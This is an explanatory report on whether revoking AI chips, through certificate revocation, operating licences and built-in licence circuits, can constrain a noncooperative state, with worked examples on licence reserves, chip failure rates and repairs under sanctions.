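# Whether revocation can constrain AI chips held by a noncooperative state

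## What does revoking an AI chip mean, and who would do it to a state?

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running artificial-intelligence models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind used in data centres. Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Revocation is one proposed way for an exporter to deal with chips that are already there, or in any other country that will not cooperate with it. To revoke a chip is to decide that the chip, or the secret key inside it, is no longer accepted or permitted. A government, the company that made the chip, or a group of states acting together may make this decision. Whoever has the power to make it is called the authority.

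Deciding to revoke a chip is easy, but a chip in another state's territory will still work unless it needs fresh permission to keep running, or people the state depends on check the chip's status and refuse to deal with it.

### What the chips do

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development and deployment. In development, engineers design a model and train it on large amounts of data, and training takes more computation than any other part of that phase. In deployment, people use the trained model, often running many copies at once. At large scale, both phases can need thousands of chips wired together in one data centre that draws a great deal of power. Losing a dozen chips would therefore have little effect on a state compared with losing a whole cluster.

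Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, so a government has little hope of withholding them. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of firms dominate the main steps of making them, so a government can keep users from getting them. Sastry and colleagues call this property "excludability". It holds best for chips that have not yet left the seller. After export, the holder controls access to them. In December 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that no widely deployed technical means existed of stopping an unauthorised user from running an AI chip after export. CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) discusses what might fill this gap. Revocation is an attempt to regain some excludability after export.

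### Keys, firmware and attestation

The tools come from computer security. A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. A manufacturer can put a unique private key, called a device key, inside a chip so that the chip can sign messages. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its control circuits.

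Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has all of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments and patents to reconstruct how the chip's confidential-computing mode works, since Nvidia publishes few details. This mode shields a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the data centre. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses in the silicon during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. At start-up the chip checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it, so an owner cannot simply load their own version. The chip then mixes its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key, and uses that key to sign an attestation, a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. The attestation contains 64 records, each with a short digital fingerprint of a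 component. The customer's verifier software compares these fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia.

The verifier also has to establish that the signature comes from a genuine Nvidia chip. It does this with certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or device. On the H100, a chain of five certificates links the attestation to Nvidia. While checking the chain, the verifier contacts an Nvidia online service to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

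Revocation originally meant declaring a digital certificate no longer valid, a practice much older than AI chips. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008), the internet's technical profile for certificates, gives ordinary reasons for doing this, such as the holder changing names or leaving an employer, or the possibility that someone has stolen the private key. The issuer adds the certificate's serial number to a signed, dated list and publishes it. Anyone about to rely on a certificate fetches a recent copy and looks for the number. Issuers publish new lists hourly, daily or weekly, so people can take that long to learn of a revocation. An online query is quicker, but whoever makes it has to trust the service that replies.

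Revoking a certificate protects the people who check the revocation list, but it doesn't disable anything the holder has. Although a dismissed employee may still have a working laptop and a private key that can sign, anyone who checks the list will stop accepting the signature. Data centre designs work the same way. In *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022), either the cloud provider or its customer maintains the list of revoked machines, devices and firmware versions, and can obtain it from the manufacturer.

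*RFC 9334*, a reference document on attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the attester as the party that produces evidence about itself, the verifier as the party that assesses the evidence, and the relying party as the one that decides what to do with the result. For example, a bank's system might refuse to transact with a computer that fails the check, or a manufacturer might send a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts one, only to devices that pass. Where a state holds the chips, the relying party would be a foreign cloud customer, a software supplier, a model's owner or some other counterparty, and the harm to the state would come from that counterparty's refusal.

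In debates about AI chips, "revocation" also has a stronger meaning, in which the authority withholds something the chip itself needs. The usual proposal is an operating licence, a signed permission that lets one chip run for a limited time or amount of work.

### Who holds the power to revoke

The authority need not be a government. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" to include AI companies, standards bodies and coalitions of states. A similarly broad definition suits chips, because different bodies hold the legal power and the technical means to revoke them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips need an export licence, but Nvidia makes the H100's keys, signs its firmware and runs the service that reports revocations. A government that wanted an H100's certificate revoked would have to persuade or compel Nvidia.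 CNAS suggests that issuing an operating licence could require agreement from several parties, including governments and companies. It expressly does not advocate a power to shut chips down remotely at will.

Nobody has openly used such a power against a state's AI chips. Pranjal Sharma, a columnist for India's *Business Standard*, wrote in November 2026 that there was no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel publicly acknowledging that it had remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation (Sharma (2026), in *Kill switch*). A company would have reasons to keep such a shutdown quiet, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened. The case for revocation therefore has to rest on chip designs and on what happened with other kinds of equipment.

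### How a state comes to hold the chips

Some of the chips arrived by ordinary purchase before relations broke down. American companies have typically needed a BIS licence to sell chips above certain technical thresholds to China since October 2022, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Before then, many Chinese firms could lawfully buy advanced chips without a licence, though firms that Washington had already blacklisted could not. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says Chinese AI companies get by on a mix of older Nvidia chips and domestic ones (Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Revoking lawfully purchased chips is awkward for the authority because the buyer paid and broke no rule. The chips may also be too old to support confidential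 computing and its attestation, which Nvidia introduced with the H100's generation. The manufacturer cannot add circuits to a chip it has already delivered, and new firmware reaches the chip only if the holder installs it.

Smuggling also makes it hard to know which chips to revoke, since an authority can put a device key on a revocation list only if it knows that the chip has been diverted. CNAS recounts a reported case involving 2,400 AI chips, in which the smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered from a reseller, installed the chips in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. According to the paper, exporters and officials have no reliable way of knowing who has a chip after export.

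It is uncertain how many chips have gone this way. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that in November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. These are allegations, and the figures count defendants rather than chips. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, which they regard as a witness. The subpoenas partly concern Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that has been under investigation since 2024 and describes its business as lawful. The November statement announced no charges against it. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, which prevents further deliveries but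 does not affect chips already delivered.

Seizure is hypothetical for now. It could happen if a foreign cloud company built a data centre in a country whose government later took over the building. The revoking authority would be well informed, because the owner would have records of its machines and every reason to share them. The state's claim to the chips would also be at its weakest. Revocation is unnecessary when a state rents computing from abroad, because the provider has the machine and can close the customer's account. Triolo notes that companies in Southeast Asia could lawfully buy advanced GPUs and rent them to Chinese firms, and in November 2026 BIS announced a rule against such remote access.

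Finally, a state might obtain chips under an international agreement and then leave it. No such agreement is in force. Ansari (2026) reviews the proposals in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and judges them to be at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. They include a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a scheme that would combine operating licences with a registry of chips. In principle, this is the authority's best position, because it would have a list of the chips, the state's earlier consent to conditions, and perhaps hardware designed for revocation. But Ansari considers the mechanisms a treaty would most need, such as metering and enforcement built into the chip, to be the least mature.

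A state could easily hold a mixture of treaty chips and older purchases, and revoking only the treaty chips would leave the older ones running.

### What the authority might be after

The most ambitious aim of revocation is to stop the chips from computing. A more modest aim is to make them worth less. CNAS presents operating licences partly as a way to reduce the value of smuggled hardware. If a buyer expects four years of use from a smuggled chip but it will halt after six months without a new licence, the buyer gets an eighth of the expected use and will not pay anything near full price. That may be enough to put the smuggler out of business, but a state that buys the chips anyway still gets six months of work out of them. A working chip can also lose value if no foreign customer will rent it and no model owner will send it a protected model.

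Deterrence works differently because the authority hopes never to switch the chips off. The state has to believe that the authority can do so and that it would. If the authority carries out the threat, deterrence has failed, and the authority has no further leverage from the chips it has stopped.

A mechanism can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. For example, a lock that a government laboratory could break in a year might still ruin the smuggling trade, while an unbreakable lock would not deter a state that was sure the authority would never dare to use it.

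### What makes a state noncooperative

"Noncooperative" describes what a state can do, regardless of its attitude towards the authority. A noncooperative state has the chips in its own buildings and can spend months or years working on them in its own laboratories, where no inspector has a right to enter. It also has legal power over the people who run the machines, so it can order a data-centre company to disconnect from the outside world and ignore foreign notices, whatever the company would prefer.

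Commercial chip security is designed for an opponent with fewer advantages than a noncooperative state. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for the H100, the attacker may control the computer around the GPU, interfere with the traffic between them, try to load other firmware and pull the GPU out of its slot. The model excludes opening the package to probe the silicon, because this is hard to do and likely to destroy the chip. But a state with thousands of chips can sacrifice some of them while it learns. Confidential computing also assumes that the customer and the data centre's operator have different interests, so the customer wants the check to be honest. In a noncooperative state they are on the same side, so neither has that reason to care about the check.

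Ansari separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries, and argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear verification, rather than a tamper-proof chip. That standard is sensible for a state inside an agreement but much less useful once the state has left, because a broken seal only helps inspectors who are allowed to see it.

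### How to tell whether a revocation has worked

Whether a revocation has constrained a state depends on what the state can still do afterwards, how soon the loss affects it, and what each side spends or gives up in the process.

A state's residual capability is what it can still do after its revocable chips stop working, and it depends on more than the number of chips disabled. The state may have domestic chips, unrevoked imports and computing rented abroad. It also keeps every model it has already trained, since a trained model is a file that can run on whatever suitable hardware remains. A revocation that disabled ninety per cent of the imported chips could therefore still leave enough computing for the use that worried the authority.

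An authority usually revokes chips to address a particular danger, so the revocation has to take effect in time. If each chip has six months of permission left when relations collapse, revocation will do nothing in a six-week crisis, though it might still hamper a training programme planned over several years. A counterparty can refuse a revoked chip as soon as it checks the chip's status, but this only affects work that involves a counterparty.

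Revocation can harm the authority as well as the state that holds the chips, as export controls have already shown. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University whom Pak interviewed, expects the tighter American rules on remote access to raise Chinese AI firms' costs and slow their work, but also says that export controls have given Chinese chipmakers their entire home market. CNAS warns that blanket controls give foreign firms a reason to remove American companies from their supply chains, which would weaken the leverage that the controls rely on. A power to revoke chips after sale could give buyers the same reason, even if the authority never used it.

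## Why does a revoked chip keep working for a state that ignores the revocation?

A revoked chip keeps working because revocation has no effect until someone checks the revocation list and acts on the result. With the H100, the customer's verifier software does the checking, and if the state that runs the chip is also its only user, the state also runs the verifier. It can then delete the check, ignore the result, or leave confidential computing switched off so that nobody requests an attestation.

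A chipmaker could build the check into the chip, so that it reads the revocation list and shuts down if it finds its own serial number. The state would then give the chip a list signed before the revocation, or no list at all. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the chip halt whenever it lacked a recent list. But a recent signed list that omits the chip is in effect a new permission to run, so the chip, unlike the H100, would need the authority's regular approval to keep working.

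Sending an "off" message doesn't solve the problem either, because the state controls every cable into the building and can disconnect the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that "there is not a reliable way to send an 'off' signal to chips" if they are in unknown locations, shielded and off the internet. It therefore proposes circuits that act as a deadman's switch, stopping the chip when authorisation fails to arrive. Disconnecting the chip doesn't get around this, because only the holder of the signing key can issue the authorisation.

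Some of the state's chips might still be online when the authority sent an "off" message, and any that could obey it would stop. This would probably work only once, because other operators would disconnect their machines as soon as they heard about it. A laboratory doing secret military work may well have been offline already.

### Three kinds of dependence

Revocation can therefore constrain a state only if the state or its chips still need permission, acceptance by counterparties, or continuing supply from outside.

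Licensing requires the least action from the authority. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would operate only with a licence, so the authority could stop them by no longer signing licences. Disconnecting the chips wouldn't help the state, because they would still need new licences and the authority wouldn't be issuing any. The chips would stop when their usage allowance ran out, which could take hours or months depending on what the authority had already granted. All this assumes that the chipmaker built in the licence requirement and that the state's engineers cannot remove it. The paper lists protection against state-level tampering among the open problems.

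Refusal by counterparties takes effect only when a foreign customer or model owner turns the business away, which can happen at the next check. A state that isolates its chips loses this outside business anyway, but it can still use them for work with its own data and models.

Cutting off supply means withholding firmware and driver updates, repairs, spare parts and new chips. The chipmaker, its authorised repairers and the exporting governments all have to take part, and resellers in third countries have to be kept from passing these goods and services on. A state can't avoid the effect by disconnecting its chips from the internet, since a burnt-out circuit board still needs a new part, but smugglers, local repair shops and a good stock of spares do help it. The effect is slow. It also hardly depends on revocation, because an exporter can stop deliveries without revoking any keys. At most,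 the revocation list would help a repair centre abroad recognise a revoked chip sent in for replacement.

### Ten thousand chips, all revoked today

Suppose a state has a cluster of 10,000 chips and the authority revokes every device key. If the state depended on nobody outside, the revocation would change only a database abroad. All 10,000 chips would still work, and the state could go on training its models.

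Suppose each chip needs a licence and has a usage allowance equal to 30 days of work at full speed. If the state runs the cluster continuously at that speed, every chip stops on day 30. In Petrie's design the allowance falls with each operation, so the state could make it last 60 days by running the chips at half speed, or save it for the most urgent jobs. The allowance starts at zero whenever a chip powers on, so restarting a chip without a new licence disables it immediately.

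Ordinary breakdowns would stop few of the chips before the 30 days ran out. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, the state's cluster would have about 86 interruptions in 30 days. Even if each one forced a different server to power off, the state would lose fewer than 700 of its 10,000 chips. A site-wide power cut would stop all of them.

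If the state depends only on supply, it can keep using the cluster as before. How long it can do so depends on how well its engineers manage without updates, how often parts break, and how many they can repair.

### Running without updates

A chip keeps working with an old driver, but the state loses bug fixes, security patches and support for newer software. Blocking downloads is also hard to enforce. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates* (Volokita, 2024) reported that Nvidia had blocked downloads of its gaming-card drivers in Russia, but that users there could still get them through a virtual private network, which disguises where a connection comes from. Intel had also blocked downloads in Russia, but *Russia* (Alcorn, 2023) relayed Russian media reports that it had quietly resumed them. Once a chipmaker has released an update to its other customers, anyone who has it can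 pass on a copy, and the chipmaker's signature on it remains valid.

Firmware bugs are more troublesome because the state cannot sign a corrected version. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a University of Illinois research system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. It reports 2,136 failures of the small processor that manages the GPU. Firmware bugs or heavy workloads can cause these failures, and almost all of them left the GPU unusable until somebody reset it. The state could keep rebooting or, as Amazon's cloud division recommends, switch that processor off and lose some speed.

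New software can also require newer drivers. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of running 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, describes training code that failed to compile because one tool did not yet support the current version of Nvidia's programming platform. A state can avoid such incompatibilities by freezing all its software at versions that work together, but it would then miss later improvements.

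### How fast the chips wear out

Most interruptions in an AI cluster can be fixed without spare parts. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a model three generations older than the B200, that ran for a year without vendor support. Resets fixed 50 of the 58 incidents. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU.

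Other clusters have done worse. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites two studies. In one, on 256 GPUs, restarting the training software fixed 73 per cent of failures. In the other, on 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7 per cent. Neither figure measures how many of the remaining failures needed new parts. *Leto* also cites evidence that the H100 has 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100, so newer chips may be less reliable than the good record of the V100s suggests.

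Published estimates of how many GPUs fail outright differ widely. Cao and colleagues had one failure among 128 GPUs, or about 0.8 per cent a year, but a single failure is too few to establish a rate, and they had tested their chips and discarded weak ones beforehand. SpaceDaily quotes an annual failure rate of 9 per cent from Meta's study of its Llama model, though that figure may include faults that a reset would fix. Lablup counts 419 interruptions in the Llama run over 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about 17 a year per 100 chips from all causes. The worst long-term record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a loss of 0.3 a year from that record, though the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer.

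If chips fail at a constant rate λ and nobody repairs any, the number left after t years is 10,000 × e^(−λt).

| Source of the rate | λ per year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.008 | 9,900 | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| SpaceDaily, citing Meta | 0.09 | 9,100 | 7,600 | 6,400 |
| *GATE*, citing Titan | 0.3 | 7,400 | 4,100 | 2,200 |

A constant failure rate is a simplification, because old chips may fail faster. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* puts the life of a heavily used data-centre GPU at one to three years, citing an anonymous Google architect. But the blogger Goedecke cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud division that it had never retired an A100 server. Companies also retire working chips because, as CITP's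 *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains, a data centre with limited power can earn more by using its electricity for newer ones. A state that cannot buy newer chips does not have this reason to retire its old ones.

### Repairs and stripped machines

Losing the vendor's repair service could hurt more than the middle row of the table suggests. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed vendor repair. At those rates, if no failed hardware returned to service, a cluster would lose between a fifth and almost half of its hardware within a year.

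China offers some evidence on whether local firms can take the vendor's place, since Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) found around a dozen small companies doing the work. One said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, at the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and another said it repaired up to 200. These are the firms' own figures, and they don't show how many repairs last. Nvidia, which has an interest in discouraging buyers, says that using restricted products without its approved support is "a nonstarter". If 9 per cent of chips needed repair each year, a 10,000-chip cluster would need about 75 repairs a month, which the larger firm could handle if its claim is true. A national stock of a million chips would need 7,500 a month, more than ten times what the two firms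 claim together.

When parts run short, engineers can strip broken machines. Suppose 100 of the 1,250 servers each have one dead GPU. A job that needs all eight GPUs in a server can then use only 1,150 servers. By taking GPUs from 13 of the damaged servers, engineers could repair the other 87 and have 1,237 complete servers. The stripped machines would also yield spare CPUs, memory and network cards. Seven of the eight parts that Cao and colleagues had to replace were CPUs or network cards, which a state can also buy from many sellers. Operators already move and reuse GPUs to fill gaps. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026), which analyses replacement records for 14,344 GPU positions in one large system, has to account for these moves.

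The least reliable servers are the obvious ones to strip for parts. Lablup found that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Some of the excluded servers still worked but had become slow, and one slow server can delay a whole training run because the others have to wait for it. Stripping works less well when the same component fails across all the servers. High-bandwidth memory was the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's job, and because it sits inside the GPU package, moving it to another chip is much harder than swapping a CPU.

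The state can also hold chips in reserve to replace those that fail. Cao and colleagues kept 10 per cent extra. If the state held 1,000 of its 10,000 chips in reserve and 9 per cent failed each year, it could keep 9,000 running for about 14 months before it had to shrink the cluster or run smaller jobs. Training can also continue on fewer chips. Salpekar and colleagues built software that lets healthy groups of GPUs keep training while a failed group restarts.

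### Doing without new chips

Repair and stripping can only preserve what the state already has. In Cao and colleagues' results, an ageing cluster of 128 V100s produced about 224,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second on a small language model with 8 billion parameters, against about 63,000 for a single new B200. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the cluster produced only about 1,500 tokens a second, against 37,000 for eight B200s, and used roughly 40 times as much electricity per token. A state with cheap power could use old chips to run small models for years and still find them of little use for large ones.

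Russia has been in roughly this position since 2022, when Nvidia ended its business there. bne IntelliNews reported that every supercomputer then operating in Russia dated from before that year's invasion of Ukraine and that they relied heavily on Nvidia chips. One of them, the technology company Yandex's Chervonenkis, uses A100 GPUs. The Insider reported that Moscow State University's older Lomonosov-2 computer regularly breaks down, though a machine of its age might do so even with Nvidia's support. The university has since obtained a newer machine worth at least $37.4 million. Its builders used Nvidia equipment bought through a Chinese intermediary, and the tender documents listed the parts under a nonexistent brand.

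## How would a chip that needs regular permission work?

Repairs can keep a state's ordinary chips running for years, but they cannot renew an operating licence. The idea of building a licence requirement into AI chips is recent. Two American research organisations published proposals in January 2024, and later designs build on them.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed putting a small protected circuit, called a "security module", on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip's firmware was up to date and any licence the authority required was current. Aarne, Fist and Withers compared the scheme to the product licences that unlock paid software.

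The RAND Corporation's working paper, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, followed on 18 January. According to its subtitle, it seeks technical ways to exempt some chips from American export controls. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, says the paper covers two mechanisms for limiting the uses of American-designed chips and analyses how someone might attack them. O'Gara and colleagues credit Kulp's group with dividing a licensing scheme into three parts: the licence, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licensed amount runs out.

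The meter could count running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved in and out of memory. The choice affects which users it limits most. A meter on data passing between chips would mainly limit jobs spread over many chips, such as training a large model, while a meter on running time would limit every job equally.

### A firmware design, step by step

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that might be ready quickly, which needs new firmware but no new circuits. The firmware would make the chip count its clock cycles, the regular pulses that time a processor's work, and halt after the number its licence allows. Every AI chip can already count cycles, and cycles track running time closely, so officials would have a simple unit for writing rules. The firmware doesn't need to distinguish between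 kinds of work because Petrie wanted only to turn chips on or off.

The licence is a small file. It contains the number of cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and a licence number that rises with each new licence. The authority signs the file with its signing key.

Suppose chip 4471 starts up, and its internal record shows that the last licence it used was number 11. Its owner has supplied a file marked as licence 12 for chip 4471, worth 10^15 cycles. The firmware checks that the chip ID in the file matches the chip's own, so that one licence cannot unlock a whole data centre. It checks that 12 is higher than 11, so that the owner cannot reuse an old licence. It checks that the number of cycles makes sense, for example that it is not negative. It also checks the file's signature against the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware. If the owner had changed 10^15 to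 10^18, the signature would no longer match the file and the chip would reject it.

If the licence passes, the chip permanently records number 12 as used, adds 10^15 cycles to its meter and begins work. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its storage for licence 13. If it finds none, it returns an error message and does no computing until somebody supplies one. None of this needs an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email the authority a list of chip IDs from another computer and carry the licences in by hand.

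The chip has to record the used licence number somewhere that the owner cannot alter. Ordinary flash memory would not work, because the owner could copy its contents before using licence 12, then restore the copy and use the licence again. Petrie suggests electronic fuses, which the chip can change only once. Some chips already use fuses to stop owners from loading old firmware. The fuses hold a rollback counter, which sets the lowest firmware version that may run and can only go up. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has rollback protection, so Petrie infers that it has suitable memory, although it isn't clear how much is free.

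An existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of memory. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences lasting about 18 days to cover five years of continuous running. With 20 bits, each licence would have to last three months. Petrie's example licence of 10^15 cycles lasts less than a week on a typical data-centre GPU, so five years of them would take about 270 bits. The authority might therefore have to grant more running time at once than it would like.

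The design also fails if the owner can go back to firmware that has no licence check. The manufacturer can load the licensing firmware and raise the rollback counter on new chips in the factory, but the owner has to do both on chips already sold. Petrie suggests that governments could order owners to update, or that owners who declined could lose their warranties and favourable treatment when they next applied to buy chips. A state that has already lost access to warranties and new chips has no reason to comply. The firmware design is therefore practical for chips an exporter has yet to ship, but it would do nothing about H100s a hostile state already has.

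### How long a refused chip keeps running

When the authority stops signing licences, the state keeps the ones it already has. Let *a* be the unused allowance in a chip, *s* the total in its stored licences, both in clock cycles, and *f* the chip's speed in cycles per second. The longest the chip can run after the refusal is

D = (a + s) / f

Petrie's example licence of 10^15 clock cycles would last about 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second (10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds).

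A policy is easier to set in whole licences. If each licence lasts L days at full speed and the state may hold n in reserve, the chip can run for up to (n + 1) × L days after a refusal, because it may have just started one licence and still have the reserve. The limit is 90 days with 30-day licences and two in reserve, and 8 days with daily licences and seven in reserve.

A state with 10,000 H100s and a full 90 days of licences could do 900,000 chip-days of work after the authority cut it off. That is roughly enough for a training run the size of Meta's Llama run described by Lablup, which used at most about 885,000 H100 chip-days. With 8 days of licences, the state could do 80,000 chip-days, less than a tenth of such a run.

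Both limits are for a refusal that comes just after the chip has started a new licence. If the refusal came at a random moment, the current licence would on average be half used, and the 30-day policy would leave about 75 days. But a state that expects a refusal can keep its reserve full, so the authority should plan for the longest delay.

D measures running time, which may be much shorter than calendar time. Petrie's licence has no expiry date, so one signed in 2027 would still work in 2030. A state could switch some of its chips off and save their licences for a crisis. Switching a chip off cancels the rest of the licence in use, but does not affect licences the chip has not started.

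An owner could stockpile licences without planning to. Suppose the authority signed 30 days of running time per chip every 30 days without checking whether the owner had used the previous 30. An owner whose chips were switched off for a fifth of the time would save 73 days' worth in a year. Petrie proposes that the authority demand an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more, so that the authority decides how large the reserve can get. Licences are also tied to particular chips, so when a chip breaks, the state cannot transfer that chip's unused licences to another.

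### Thousands of checks instead of one

In the firmware design, a single check determines whether the chip may run, so anyone who defeats it unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which must be built into new chips.

The chip contains many blocks of circuitry, each with its own usage allowance and a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. Each operation uses up one unit of the block's allowance, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. AI calculations pass through many blocks, so a chip with many disabled blocks would give wrong answers or none. To use the chip without permission, a state would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

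To renew its allowance, each block uses a circuit that turns random electrical noise into a nonce, a single-use 128-bit number. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority, which signs a licence for each nonce that is valid for that nonce only. When the licences come back, each block checks the signature and the nonce, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance. The next renewal needs a new nonce. Petrie calculates that the chance of a new nonce matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about one in 10^25, so saving old licences for reuse is pointless. The chip therefore doesn't need to use scarce fuses to keep a permanent record of used licence numbers.

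The firmware design stores the authority's public key in the firmware, so a chipmaker could release a signed version with a different key or no licence check. In the 2025 design, the manufacturer builds the key into the circuit's layout, where nobody can change it afterwards. That protects the scheme if someone steals the chipmaker's firmware-signing key or a government pressures the company, but it also prevents the authority from replacing the key on chips it has already licensed. If the authority lost every copy of its own signing key, those chips would be permanently useless. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, and separate keys for different batches of chips so that one theft doesn't unlock them all.

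The main version of the block holds no secrets for an attacker to extract, but its random nonces, unlike firmware licences, don't identify a chip. To know which chip it was approving, the authority would have to trust whoever sent the nonce or require the chip to sign it with a device key. The lack of identification would make it harder to refuse a few smuggled chips while licensing the rest of a company's machines. It matters less if the authority is refusing a whole state, unless an approved company abroad agrees to submit the state's nonces as its own.

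The blocks would take up little of the chip. Petrie cites a signature-checking circuit that needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and rounds this up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie treats this share of the transistors as a share of the area, but the blocks would take up more area if their transistors were packed less tightly than those in the rest of the chip. The estimate also leaves out the circuits that carry nonces and licences to and from the blocks. Even so, three times Petrie's estimate would be only 1.5 per cent. The engineering work could cost more than the silicon. Thousands of extra blocks would complicate the layout, and a flaw in them could disable chips whose owners had valid licences.

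### Can a state still save up permission?

With the firmware design, a state can stockpile valid licences. Nonces prevent this because each licence must match a number that the block has already generated, so nobody can request next month's licence until the block generates next month's nonce.

The state could still build up an allowance inside the chip. In Petrie's design, each valid licence adds to the allowance, and the paper sets no ceiling. Once a block accepts a licence, it can generate another nonce and receive another licence. If the authority signed every nonce it received, a state could load 90 daily licences in an afternoon. In the formula, *s* would be zero and *a* would be 90 days, so the state could run its chips for as long as under the 30-day policy with two licences in reserve.

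Allowance already loaded onto a chip is easier to lose than licences that haven't been loaded, because it resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. The state would have to keep every loaded chip switched on until it wanted to use it. Chips left idle would keep their allowance, but ordinary faults would still cut power to some of them. At the interruption rate in Meta's training job, a 10,000-chip cluster could lose the allowance on about 2,070 chips in 90 days. Generators would protect the rest from power cuts.

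To prevent the build-up, the authority could sign only one day's worth of licences per chip per day, but it would need to know which chip each nonce came from. Alternatively, the chipmaker could design the blocks so that each licence reset the allowance to one day's work instead of adding to it. That limit would hold even if an official signed too many nonces by mistake, and the authority wouldn't have to identify each chip. But honest users would never have more than a day's work in reserve.

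### Short licences and honest users

A refusal and a broken connection have the same effect on a chip, since no licence arrives in either case. Any reserve that keeps an honest company's chips running through a network failure will therefore also keep a state's chips running after a refusal. The table shows this for five policies. The last column assumes that contact fails just as the current licence runs out, the worst moment for an honest user.

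| Licence length | Licences in reserve | Longest run after refusal | Loss of contact that any user can ride out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 1 day | none |
| 1 day | 7 | 8 days | 7 days |
| 6.8 days | 2 | 20 days | 14 days |
| 30 days | 0 | 30 days | none |
| 30 days | 2 | 90 days | 60 days |

Daily licences with seven in reserve are better than a single 30-day licence. They stop a refused chip within 8 days instead of 30, and an honest user always has at least a week's cover, whereas the holder of a single 30-day licence may have none on its last day. As the two right-hand columns show, the longest delay after refusal always exceeds an honest user's guaranteed cover by the length of one licence, so splitting the same amount of permission into shorter licences narrows the gap.

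More licences mean more administration. With firmware licences, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 10,000 small files a day. In the block design, every block needs its own licence, so the same cluster would need 100 million signatures a day if each chip had 10,000 blocks. A million such chips would need ten billion a day, or about 116,000 every second. O'Gara and colleagues' open questions include how large each licence would be and how licences would be checked across hundreds of thousands of chips.

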